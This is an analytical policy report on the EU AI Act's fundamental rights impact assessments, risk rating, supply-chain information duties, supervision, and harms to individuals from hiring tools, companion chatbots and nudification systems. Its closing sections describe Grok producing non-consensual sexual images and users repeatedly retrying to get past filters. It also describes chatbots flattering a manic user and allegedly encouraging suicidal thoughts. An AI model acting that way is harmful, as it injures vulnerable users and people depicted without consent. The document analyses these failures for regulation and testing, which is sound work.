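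The draft questionnaire covers the six elements of Article 27(1): the process in which the system is used, the period and frequency of use, the people affected, the risks to them, human oversight, and the measures to take if the risks materialise. Deployers can start collecting most of the answers now. Following the article's structure makes the questionnaire easy to check against the law, but it will have the same omissions as the law unless the Commission adds questions on matters such as necessity or alternatives to the system.

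Neither Article 27(1) nor the Commission's announcement of the draft mentions a duty to identify the general-purpose model underlying a system. The closest requirement is element (d), under which deployers must take account of the information from the system's provider. The city should record the model's name and version in its answer on element (a), whether or not a question requires it. Without that record, the city may not notice when the supplier replaces the model, and an authority that learns of a bias in the model can't tell which deployers are affected. Deployers could answer an explicit question in one line, and the consultation is an obvious chance to propose adding one.

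The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), called on the Commission to hold a meaningful public consultation on the template and to develop guidance on conducting FRIAs. The Commission is now doing both, at least in form. Deployers could also volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try out the draft on one of their systems. The AI Office may choose among the volunteers to get a balance of uses, sizes and member states.

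The Act has no binding rule on consulting the people affected by a particular system, but CECU wants them to participate actively in each FRIA. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint that sets out a participatory process for deployers, starts from Recital 96, which suggests involving stakeholders. The practical argument for consultation is strong in the city's case, because claimants and their advisers may know things that the city's staff would be unlikely to think of. For example, they may know that people often copy stock phrases from a translated guide and that the tool treats identical wording as a sign of fraud.

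### Levels, scores and averages

The Act requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for rating them. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has a matrix-based method, and Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that it has released free software for Windows, macOS and Linux. The user rates four risk indicators for each affected right: the probability of harm, the exposure (how much of the relevant population the harm could reach), the gravity of the harm, and the effort needed to overcome or reverse it. Probability and exposure determine likelihood, while gravity and effort determine severity.

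*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects that is closely related to the Catalan model. Mantelero also led the work on that model, so the two are hardly independent. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor gives each right one of four levels for likelihood and one of four for severity, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Mantelero's note comes from the Commission's research department and describes its method as aligned with the AI Act, but it is not official guidance, and a deployer that follows it gets no legal protection.

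A guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights focuses more on the process around the ratings. It divides the work into five phases, including a decision on whether to deploy the system and consultation with affected groups. A city could use this guide to organise the work and either of the others to rate the risks.

Splitting likelihood into probability and exposure removes an ambiguity in the city's assessment. The tool is virtually certain to wrongly delay some eligible families each year, but the chance for any one family is under 5%, so the city could rate the likelihood as very high or low depending on which it means. With separate indicators, the probability is very high and the exposure is low, and the city might reasonably rate the overall likelihood as medium. For discrimination, both indicators are very high because all 8,000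 second-language claimants face the higher error rate, including those who are not flagged.

The city's ratings, before it takes any new measures, might look like this:

| Right in the Charter | Likelihood | Severity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and housing assistance | Medium | High | 1,840 eligible families wait for money, and the city wrongly refuses 424 of them |
| Non-discrimination, which covers language | Very high | High | Wrongful refusals are 2.6 times as likely for second-language claimants |
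| Effective remedy | Medium | High | People who struggle with the language rarely complain |
| Rights of the child | Low | Very high | A family with children could lose its home after a wrong refusal |
| Personal data | Medium | Low | The tool reads data that the city already held |

Turning these levels into numbers and averaging them can make the tool appear safer than it is, because rights it barely affects lower the average. Suppose low is 1 and very high is 4, and the city multiplies likelihood by severity. Non-discrimination then scores 12, social assistance and effective remedy 6 each, the rights of the child 4 and personal data 2. The average is 6 out of a possible 16, which looks moderate. If the city adds three rights that the tool barely affects, with a score of 1 each, the average falls to about 4.1, although nothing has changed for any claimant.

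Even without averaging, scores would make the city's priorities depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The levels are ranks, so "high" is worse than "medium", but nobody has shown that it is one and a half times as bad. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, the risk to social assistance scores 6 and the risk to children scores 4. If the city numbers them 1, 2, 4 and 10, which is no less defensible when the worst outcome is homelessness, the order reverses, with 8 for social assistance and 10 for children.

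Numerical scoring still has advantages. A fixed formula makes it harder for an assessor to understate an inconvenient risk, and an authority that receives hundreds of FRIAs could use scores to decide which to read first. Verbal levels can be just as arbitrary if nobody defines them. But most of these advantages come from measuring, which the city can do without scoring rights. An outsider can check a finding that the city wrongly refuses 168 second-language claims a year and compare it with next year's figure, but can't do either with a score of 12.

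Averaging across rights is much harder to defend. It lets a low risk to personal data offset a high risk of discrimination, even though careful handling of a family's data does not make up for the loss of its housing benefit. Courts do weigh rights against each other, but they have to give reasons why one interest justifies restricting another, and averaging does not supply those reasons. The city still needs to reach an overall decision. It can start from the right with the highest risk rating, as long as it also considers how the harms combine, because the same family may face a long delay, a letter it can't read and an eviction notice.

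### Choosing measures and triggers

The city should first compare the tool with what the city would do without it. Suppose that before the tool, caseworkers wrongly delayed 6% of eligible claims, whatever the claimant's language. That was 2,400 claims a year, 480 of them in a second language. The tool has cut the total to 1,840 but raised the number for second-language claimants to 560. Most people are better off, but a group that already had more difficulty is worse off, so the lower total doesn't settle whether the use is acceptable.

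Two changes to the tool look promising. The city could raise the threshold for a flag, which in its tests lowers the error rates to 5% and 3%. This leaves 1,360 wrongful flags, 480 fewer than before, but the gap between the groups is still two percentage points, and more ineligible claims get through. Alternatively, it could limit the tool to the form's structured fields, excluding free text. In the tests, this lowers the second-language rate to 4%, which closes the gap and removes 240 wrongful flags but leaves the other 1,600.

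The city chooses the second change because a gap that it could remove at little cost would be very hard to justify legally. To reduce the harm from the remaining errors, it pays benefit provisionally if a check takes more than five working days. This makes a wrongful flag much less harmful, but the city won't recover some of the money. It also gives second-language claims to caseworkers who read the language. If they recognise 80% of wrongful flags, as their colleagues do, wrongful refusals in this group fall from 168 to 64 a year, and the wrongful refusal rate is 0.8% for everyone. The city can now lower its rating for discrimination, but 320 eligible families a year are still wrongly refused, so it also needs an appeal procedure that people can use in their own language.

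The FRIA should end with the events that will start a new assessment. For the city, these could be:

- The wrongful flag rates of the two groups differ by more than one percentage point in any quarter.
- The supplier replaces the underlying model, or changes the tool's instructions or intended purpose.
- The city starts to use the flags for another benefit or for fraud investigations.
- The share of second-language claims rises from 20% to more than 30%.
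- Caseworkers overrule the tool much less often than they did in the first months, which may mean that they have stopped checking.

The one-point threshold in the first item is a compromise. With 2,000 second-language claims and 8,000 others in a quarter, and a true rate of 4% in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of more than one point against second-language claimants in about one in 50 quarters. A half-point threshold would cause false alarms much more often, and staff would soon ignore them. The calculation also assumes the city finds out which flags were wrong, so it has to recheck a random sample of refused claims rather than wait for appeals.

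### What studies of practice have found

There is little evidence on how organisations assess rights, partly because no deployer has yet had to carry out a FRIA under the general duty. The most relevant study is by the EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), which interviewed providers and deployers of AI systems, as well as AI experts, in Germany, Ireland and other member states. The study, published in December 2025, covered high-risk areas such as employment, policing and public benefits.

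It found that many of those who develop or use such systems don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. They tended to think of privacy, data protection and discrimination more than other rights. In the city's case, such an assessment would include the first entry a data protection officer thinks of but leave out the rights of the child and the right to a remedy. Mantelero's note gives examples of what such an assessment can miss. An educational companion robot, for instance, may affect freedom of thought and cultural diversity as well as children's privacy.

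The agency also calls for oversight authorities to have enough money, staff and technical support. These resources matter more for the FRIA than for most duties, because the deployer assesses itself and nobody has to approve the result. If the authority files the completed template without reviewing it, the deployer has little reason to do more than the form requires.

The Catalan authority's pilots are more encouraging. Organisations applied its method to real systems in education, personnel management, health care and welfare services, which suggests that a FRIA is feasible without an enormous research effort. But these organisations took part in a project with the authority and had help from people who knew the method well, which a small town filling in the template alone in 2027 will not have.

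Neither source can show how common good or bad assessments are. Interviewees are not a random sample, and people who agree to discuss their approach to rights may well be more conscientious than those who decline. Their descriptions of their own practice may also differ from what they do. The agency completed its interviews before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, so the study can't show how deployers will use the new cross-references to a DPIA.

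The larger gap is that these studies examine how people carry out assessments, not whether anyone is better off afterwards. To find out, researchers would need figures like the city's on wrongful refusals before and after the FRIA, and the same figures from comparable cities that had not done one. The staggered start of the duty could make this possible, because some public bodies will have to assess their systems from December 2027, while others with older systems have until August 2030. The comparison would work only if both groups begin recording their errors before December 2027.

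## Passing findings between model provider, system provider and deployer

The city in case A had to run its own test to discover that its tool makes more mistakes on claims written in a second language. If the weakness comes from the underlying model, the model's provider could have measured it long before the city bought the tool. Whether the city hears of it in time depends on what the model's provider tells the software firm that built the tool, and what that firm tells the city. The Act gives the city no right to information directly from the model's provider. The model provider's duty to inform already applies, but none of the software firm's duties to the city apply until December 2027.

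### What the model's provider must tell the software firm

Article 53 of the amended Act, in Osborne Clarke's edition, requires providers of general-purpose models to write two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the provider gives to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The second is for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their duties under the Act. It must also contain the items in Annex XII, including the model's intended tasks, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data.

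Annex XII does not require results by language, so a provider could complete every item without revealing that the model reads claims in some languages less well. But the annex is only a minimum. A software firm can hardly manage the risks to benefit claimants if it doesn't know about this weakness, so a provider that knows about it should have to disclose it as a limitation. The Act is less clear about how precise the provider must be. A warning that performance may vary between languages is true of almost every language model and gives the firm nothing to act on. The firm needs to know which languages and tasks the provider tested, on which version of the model, and what the error rates were.

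The provider can withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information, which could reasonably include test questions, since they lose their value once they leak, and some details of the training data. An error rate is harder to defend as a secret, because it shows how well the product works rather than how the company made it. A provider that never tested the language is a bigger problem, since it has no known limitation to report.

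Providers of free, open-source models don't have to write either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. A firm that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have to find the gap on its own.

### What the software firm must tell the city

Under Article 9, the software firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the tool poses to fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. Before selling the tool, the firm must test it against metrics and thresholds that the firm sets in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. In a housing benefit tool, poor performance on claims made in a second language is foreseeable even if the model's provider has not warned the firm.

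The firm's test can still miss the higher error rate for second-language claims. Suppose the firm sets a limit of 5% wrongful flags overall, and 5% of its test claims are in a second language. If the tool has the same error rates as in the city, 7% for second-language claims and 4% for the rest, its overall rate is 0.05 × 7% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.15%, and it passes. In a city where 40% of eligible claims are in a second language, the same tool would wrongly flag 5.2% and exceed the limit. With a separate limit for each language group, the firm would have caught the problem before the sale. Article 10 also requires test data to suit the people on whom customers will use the tool, so the firm would struggle to defend its sample if it sells to such cities.

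The city learns the results from the instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's text of Article 13, these must state the tool's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and any that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. They must also give the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A firm that knows language affects accuracy must disclose that, even if it argues that a breakdown by language is not appropriate. If the city knows only the average of 4.15%, it will expect about 1,660 wrongful flags a year instead of 1,840 and will have no reason to expect a difference between groups.

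Article 13 does not require the instructions to name the underlying model or to include the raw test results. The city can ask for both, preferably before it signs the contract. The most useful figures would be error rates by language, with the number of claims behind each rate. The city should also ask for notice before the firm replaces the model, because the figures may not hold for the new one.

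### The new duties in Article 25

The Digital Omnibus strengthened two provisions that could help information reach the people who need it. The first, Article 25(4), requires the software firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The European Parliament and Council added AI models to the supplies covered by the article, so the firm now has an express legal basis for asking the model's provider for error rates by language.

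However, the agreement has no fixed minimum content. A small software firm has little bargaining power against one of the largest model companies and will probably have to accept standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, which would help small firms most.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is unclear how a firm can get a written agreement from a company that simply posts its model online. The licence might count as that agreement if it covered the necessary information and assistance, but open-source licences usually don't.

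Article 25(2) applies when someone takes over the role of provider, as a city does if it starts ranking benefit claims with a general office assistant. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the city. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, this includes:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and failure modes
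- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

With this help, the city could ask where the assistant is known to fail and test it on claims written in a second language before it affects any family.

The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is defensible, since a company that has ruled out a use should not have to support it. But a city that ignores the restriction takes on all the duties of a provider without any right to the information it needs to fulfil them, and its claimants bear the consequences. The exception also gives makers of general assistants a good reason to rule out high-risk uses in their terms, even if they expect some customers to ignore those terms.

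The city might instead try to rely on Article 25(4), which has no such exception and covers suppliers of AI systems as well as models. The supplier would reply that this reading makes the exception in Article 25(2) pointless, and a court might well agree.

Even where Article 25(2) applies, the original provider can protect its trade secrets. But breaching either paragraph can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, which should make large suppliers take requests more seriously.

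### How a finding travels back up

Once the tool is in use, the city is likely to learn things that companies further up the supply chain don't know. Article 26 requires the city to monitor the tool and, where relevant, to inform the software firm. If the city has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the firm or its distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. These duties go further than anything in Article 27. A serious gap found during the city's FRIA could trigger them, but the test comes from product safety law and is open to interpretation, so a deployer that wants to keep its tool has a reason to describe the gap mildly.

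Article 72 requires the software firm to collect and analyse such information throughout the tool's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning this monitoring, with a voluntary template instead of the binding one that the Act originally required. If the firm finds that the tool breaches the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool and, where applicable, inform its other customers, so other cities can learn of a problem that one city found.

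Serious incidents must be reported faster. The city must immediately inform the software firm and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the firm must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred once it has established a link between the tool and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the firm or, where applicable, the city becomes aware of the incident. The authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Commission must be told immediately.

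A death is easy to recognise as a serious incident, but a gap between 7% and 4% becomes one only when somebody concludes that it breaks the law. Here the city would have to conclude that about its own conduct. Samwald and colleagues assure model providers in the Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but Article 73 contains no such assurance for software firms or deployers. If a court finds discrimination a year later, the tool's logs may already have been deleted, because the Act generally requires deployers to keep them for only six months.

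The model provider may not hear of this, because the Act does not oblige the software firm to report incidents to it. Samwald and colleagues recognise that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before the model provider learns of an incident. They encourage model providers to cooperate with the firms that build on their models, including through information-sharing agreements. The software firm could ask for an information-sharing clause in its Article 25(4) contract, and would benefit if the model provider then corrected the weakness.

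### Who supervises whom

The AI Office and national authorities share supervision of AI systems. Under Article 75, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a model from the system provider's own corporate group, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

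Deployers remain under national supervision unless they are also the system's provider or belong to the provider's group. The table shows how this applies to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Supervisor of the system's provider | Recipient of the FRIA notice |
|---|---|---|
| A city uses a benefits tool that a software firm built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
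| A city uses a benefits tool made by the model's own provider | AI Office | National authority |
| A bank builds its own credit-scoring tool on another company's model | Normally the national financial supervisor | Normally the national financial supervisor |
| A police force uses a software firm's tool to predict reoffending | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
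| A model company runs a private hospital and screens job applicants with its own tool | AI Office | AI Office |

When a city buys its tool from the model's own provider, the AI Office decides whether that company tested the tool properly and wrote adequate instructions. But evidence that the company failed to do so may be in a FRIA held by the national authority. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate, and the AI Office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act.

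Such companies also send their incident reports to the AI Office, which must forward the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. If that country is Ireland and the city is in Portugal, the Portuguese authority may have to rely on the city's own report.

According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus, when the AI Office supervises a platform, it should start from the risk assessments and audits that the platform carries out under the Digital Services Act. But authorities may use information obtained under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

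### Who can read the documents

The AI Office receives the Model Report and gets unredacted access to the company's Safety and Security Framework within five business days of the company confirming the Framework. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. The same confidentiality rules apply when a national authority holds a FRIA.

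More information about FRIAs becomes public, at least for public bodies. Their entries in the EU database include summaries of the FRIA and the DPIA, and a link to the provider's entry for the system. Annex VIII, in Osborne Clarke's edition, requires the provider's entry to include the instructions for use, except in policing, migration and border control. A housing charity could therefore compare the accuracy the software firm advertised with what the city found, if the city's summary is detailed enough.

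Banks and insurers don't normally have to register their use, so the public may learn nothing about their FRIAs. The non-public entries of police, migration and border authorities don't have to include a FRIA summary. A deployer can publish more than the Act requires, as long as it respects its duties of confidentiality.

Equality bodies and other authorities that enforce fundamental rights law can see much more, because under Article 77 they can request any information or documents that the market surveillance authority holds under the Act and that they need for their work. Where necessary, the market surveillance authority must obtain missing documents from the provider or deployer. The European Parliament and Council removed the article's reference to Annex III systems, which may widen access. But access probably doesn't extend to the Model Report, because the AI Office receives that report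 as the supervisor of models and not as a market surveillance authority.

If the equality body can't tell from the documents whether an infringement has occurred, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. This could be very useful for the language gap, because the equality body could have the tool tested on pairs of claims that differ only in language, without waiting for claimants to complain.

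### Whether anyone reads the two documents together

The Act does not require anyone to read a Model Report and a FRIA together. The two usually go to different authorities. Even when the AI Office receives both, as with the private hospital, it has no duty to compare them.

The Act comes closest in Article 75(3). Suppose a national authority is investigating the benefits tool and suspects that the error comes from the model. It can first ask the model's provider for the technical documentation, which includes evaluation results. If it can't finish its investigation because it can't get the information it needs, despite all appropriate efforts, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could then compare the city's FRIA with the model's test results. Confidentiality should not prevent this, because Article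 78 preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information.

The authority can use this procedure only if it is already investigating a particular high-risk system, and the AI Office decides what is relevant. The Model Report may also contain nothing useful, since the company may have decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk. In that case, the technical documentation is more likely to help, provided the company tested the language.

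A pattern across many FRIAs would be harder to trace to a model. If 40 cities using nine different tools, all built on one model, reported the same weakness, their notices would go to authorities in different countries, and no authority would have to forward them to the AI Office or look for a common cause. The Commission could search the cities' summaries, because it runs the EU database and entries must be machine-readable. It might find all 40 cities and nine tools, but the registration form has no field for the underlying model, so the Commission would have to ask the nine firms which model they used.

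Once officials had identified the model, national authorities could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's provider, and the AI Office could tell the provider about the pattern directly. But the Act does not require any authority to try to identify the model.

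## Checking for harms to individuals that neither assessment reaches

An authority can compare findings only if someone was required to make them. A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants doesn't have to carry out a FRIA, and neither does a company that runs a companion chatbot or a website that generates fake nude images from people's photographs.

The model-level assessment fills part of this gap. If the product runs on a model with systemic risk and the model's provider follows the Code, the provider must at least consider discrimination, public mental health and non-consensual intimate images in its open search. It can still drop each of them as not systemic, and so neglect harms that the law covers. If the product runs on a smaller model, neither assessment covers these harms. A rejected applicant or the woman in a faked photograph will rarely know which kind of model was involved.

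### A private employer that ranks applicants

The retailer in case C ranks CVs with a tool built on a frontier model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several open models and commercial ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whom to interview, using CVs that signalled different races and genders. When they added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Earlier work had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent such gaps.

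For a retailer with 10,000 applicants in each of two groups, a gap of 12 percentage points would mean 1,200 fewer interviews for one group. That was the largest gap in the study, and other studies have found smaller ones. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. Women scored higher than men with the same qualifications, but Black men scored lower than white men. The paper estimates that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

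Both studies used American racial categories and models that their developers have since replaced, so neither shows how biased a European retailer's tool is today. Their results also differ for Black men, who gained in one set-up and lost in the other. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit to predict which applicants its own tool will disadvantage.

There is a reasonable case for exempting private employers from the FRIA. If 500 shops use the same hiring tool, their FRIAs would mostly repeat one another, and most of the shops would have too few applicants to measure anything. The tool's supplier can test it once for all of them, as Article 9 requires. The Act also requires the shops to monitor the tool, tell applicants that it is in use and assign someone to oversee it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and discrimination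 law applies whether or not anyone has assessed the tool.

The point about cost is right for small employers. If a tool recommends about half of all applicants, a shop would need about 270 applicants in each group to detect a 12-point gap, and about 4,400 in each to detect a three-point gap. A national supermarket chain could have enough applicants to detect either gap, but a shop with 50 a year does not. But the duty to carry out a FRIA under Article 27 does not depend on size. A village council that screens a few dozen applicants has to carry one out, while a chain that screens 100,000 does not. If cost was the concern, a threshold based on the number of applicants would have addressed it better.

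Testing by the supplier alone could miss bias, because the bias in Karvonen and Marks's study appeared when they added the kind of detail that customers supply. The supplier should test a range of invented employers, but it can't test every combination of careers page and instruction about how selective to be, and only the retailer knows which combination it uses. An applicant's right to an explanation doesn't help much either, since an explanation of one rejection won't reveal that a whole group has been interviewed less often.

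Suppliers of many tools may not have to test them at all, because there is a grace period for products already on the market by December 2027. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights groups, warns that this gives suppliers a reason to put products on the market before the deadline. It also criticises a change to the public register. A supplier that decides its recruitment tool is not high-risk must still register it, but the public entry no longer has to give the reasons. A rejected applicant will therefore find it harder to know how to challenge the classification.

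It therefore seems sound to leave out small employers but not the largest ones. A large retailer can voluntarily and quite cheaply do the most useful part of a FRIA by running several hundred of its past CVs through the tool under different names, with the instructions it uses in actual hiring. This requires no data on anyone's ethnic origin.

### A chatbot that harms its users

The companion chatbot in case D is usually not high-risk, and neither is a general assistant that someone confides in.

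In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, a chatbot with 10 million weekly users in the EU would have about 15,000 users in the first group and 7,000 in the second each week.

These figures measure how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, not how many it harms. According to US government surveys, about 5% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Some of them may find the chatbot helpful. OpenAI also used its own detection methods and warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure.

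*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) comes closer to testing cause and effect. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it longer. Four weeks is also too short to show much about the effects of having an AI companion for years.

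The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. A lawsuit is an accusation and can't show how common such cases are, but the evidence is serious enough that someone should have to check a chatbot for this harm before its release.

Legislators had defensible reasons for not classifying chatbots as high-risk. Most conversations are harmless or useful, and the label would impose the same paperwork on a recipe assistant as on a companion chatbot. Listing chatbots in Annex III would rarely have produced a FRIA in any case, because Article 27 doesn't cover most of the companies behind them. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that general-purpose systems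 can fall under the Act's prohibited practices. These include using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation.

These bans work best against a company that designs its companion chatbot to make users feel guilty when they try to leave. They fit less well when a chatbot agrees too readily with a user. If a man in a manic episode describes his plan to give away his savings and the chatbot praises his courage, it may do him great harm without using any technique that a court would call purposefully manipulative. Telling him that he is talking to a machine won't help him much either. The objection about recipe assistants supports a narrow category, such as products marketed for companionship or emotional support, but doesn't justify leaving out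 chatbots altogether.

### Whether "public mental health" brings the harm back

The Code offers another way to check for such harms. Samwald and colleagues include risks to "public mental health" among the examples that signatories must draw upon when they list possible systemic risks. A provider of a frontier model therefore can't leave mental health off its initial list by saying that it is a matter for the companies that build chatbots.

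To stay in the assessment, the risk has to meet the Act's three conditions, two of which seem possible to meet. The definition names public health, which includes mental health, though the provider would have to look at effects across many users because one user's crisis is not a public health problem. A tendency to flatter or to encourage delusions can also spread from the model to every companion app built on it.

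It is harder to judge whether the risk meets the condition of being specific to high-impact capabilities. The most advanced models can hold a coherent conversation for weeks, remember what a user has confided and adapt to their mood, all of which may deepen dependence. But people became strongly attached to Replika, a companion app, years ago, when it ran on far weaker models.

As with discrimination, the answer also depends on whether the provider counts the total harm. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 gave responses that OpenAI considered undesirable 9% of the time, compared with 23% for the previous version. The updated model poses less risk per conversation, but the number of bad responses would still rise if people took such problems to it more than about 2.6 times as often as they did to the previous one.

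OpenAI's tests also suggest that providers can assess mental health risks at model level. The company defined a good response, measured two versions against that definition and found a difference. A provider could do this before release and add tests of long conversations, because a model that responds well at first may respond badly after two hundred messages. The tests still depend on the company's own definition of a good response, so outside clinicians would need to check it.

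Assessing harmful manipulation, as every signatory must, might also reveal harms to individuals. But the Code defines that risk in terms of strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or important decision-makers. This definition doesn't fit a chatbot that is too agreeable, because its agreeableness isn't strategic. A provider that tests only whether its model can change voters' minds will learn little about how the model affects a lonely teenager.

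The phrase "public mental health" therefore puts the harm on the provider's list of risks but doesn't guarantee that anyone tests for it. It also doesn't cover an AI companion that runs on a small model. Even with a frontier model, the provider can't see everything that matters, because the company that builds the companion writes its personality, decides whether it messages users who have been away, and sets the age limit. That company should test the finished product itself, though neither Article 27 nor Article 55 requires this.

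Privacy risks are similarly split between the model and its use. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, that cover both chatbot memory and leaks of training data. A model's provider can test whether the model repeats personal data from its training, but the developer of a companion app decides what the app stores about a user and for how long. This gap is smaller than the one for mental health, since the GDPR applies to both companies and will often require a DPIA for the app.

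### What Grok and the nudification sites did

For sexual images of real people, legislators chose a ban instead of an assessment. They had in mind "nudification" sites, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude or sex video of the person in it, and chatbots such as Grok, which is built into the social network X. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that the sites had been spreading for years but that Grok drew the most public attention. At the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce huge numbers of sexualised images of people who had not consented, including children.

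Estimates of the scale differ, partly because they count different things. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to thousands of nude images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear.

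In January, X responded to the outcry by restricting Grok's ability to undress real people in images. The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act that month. The AI Act gave regulators much less basis for acting, because it did not yet ban such systems and Grok's image tool was not a listed high-risk use.

The model-level assessment also applies differently to Grok and the nudification sites. xAI, which develops Grok, has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it would have to consider this harm for a model with systemic risk. But it could drop the risk on the ground that much weaker models produce the same pictures. People can therefore use a tool to humiliate a very large number of others in under two weeks without the tool creating a "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

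The sites can avoid even that first step. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that at least two of ten leading sites sent photographs to a model that the sites labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If that model is below the compute threshold, it is in the same position as the model in case E.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The headline figure of one in six women members should be read with caution because it includes search results for pages that may have been removed or may never have shown a fake. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. In addition, 22 members had a page with their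 name and biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool, so a visitor could make an image immediately. This finding may be more useful for understanding how the harm comes about.

### The two prohibitions

The Digital Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, unless national law recognises a right to do so, for example for a police investigation.

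The legislators prohibited providers from offering a system in only two situations, because a ban on every system capable of making such pictures would have outlawed most general image generators. The first is when the system's purpose is to make the prohibited material. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second situation requires all three conditions, so a provider with good safeguards can still offer a powerful image generator.

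| System | Does the ban apply to its provider? |
|---|---|
| A site that offers to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph | Yes, this is its purpose |
| A chatbot that undresses people when users ask | Yes, the result is foreseeable and repeatable, and nothing prevents it |
| The same chatbot with strong, up-to-date filters, which one user gets round once | Probably not, if the provider then fixes the weakness |
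| An image model that someone else retrains to produce nudes | Probably not for the original provider, but yes for whoever offers the retrained version |

"Foreseeable" is the easier term to apply. After Grok, no company that lets users edit photographs of people can plausibly claim it didn't expect anyone to try this. "Reproducible" suggests that users can get the result again by similar means, which would exclude a one-off image. The Act doesn't say how often an attempt has to succeed.

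Suppose a chatbot's filters block 99% of attempts to generate a prohibited image. A user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^100), if the attempts are independent. A determined user could therefore get an image within an afternoon, even though a provider might call a 1% success rate a rare failure. A million attempts a month would produce 10,000 images. A sensible test would measure what a persistent user can obtain as well as the success rate of a single request.

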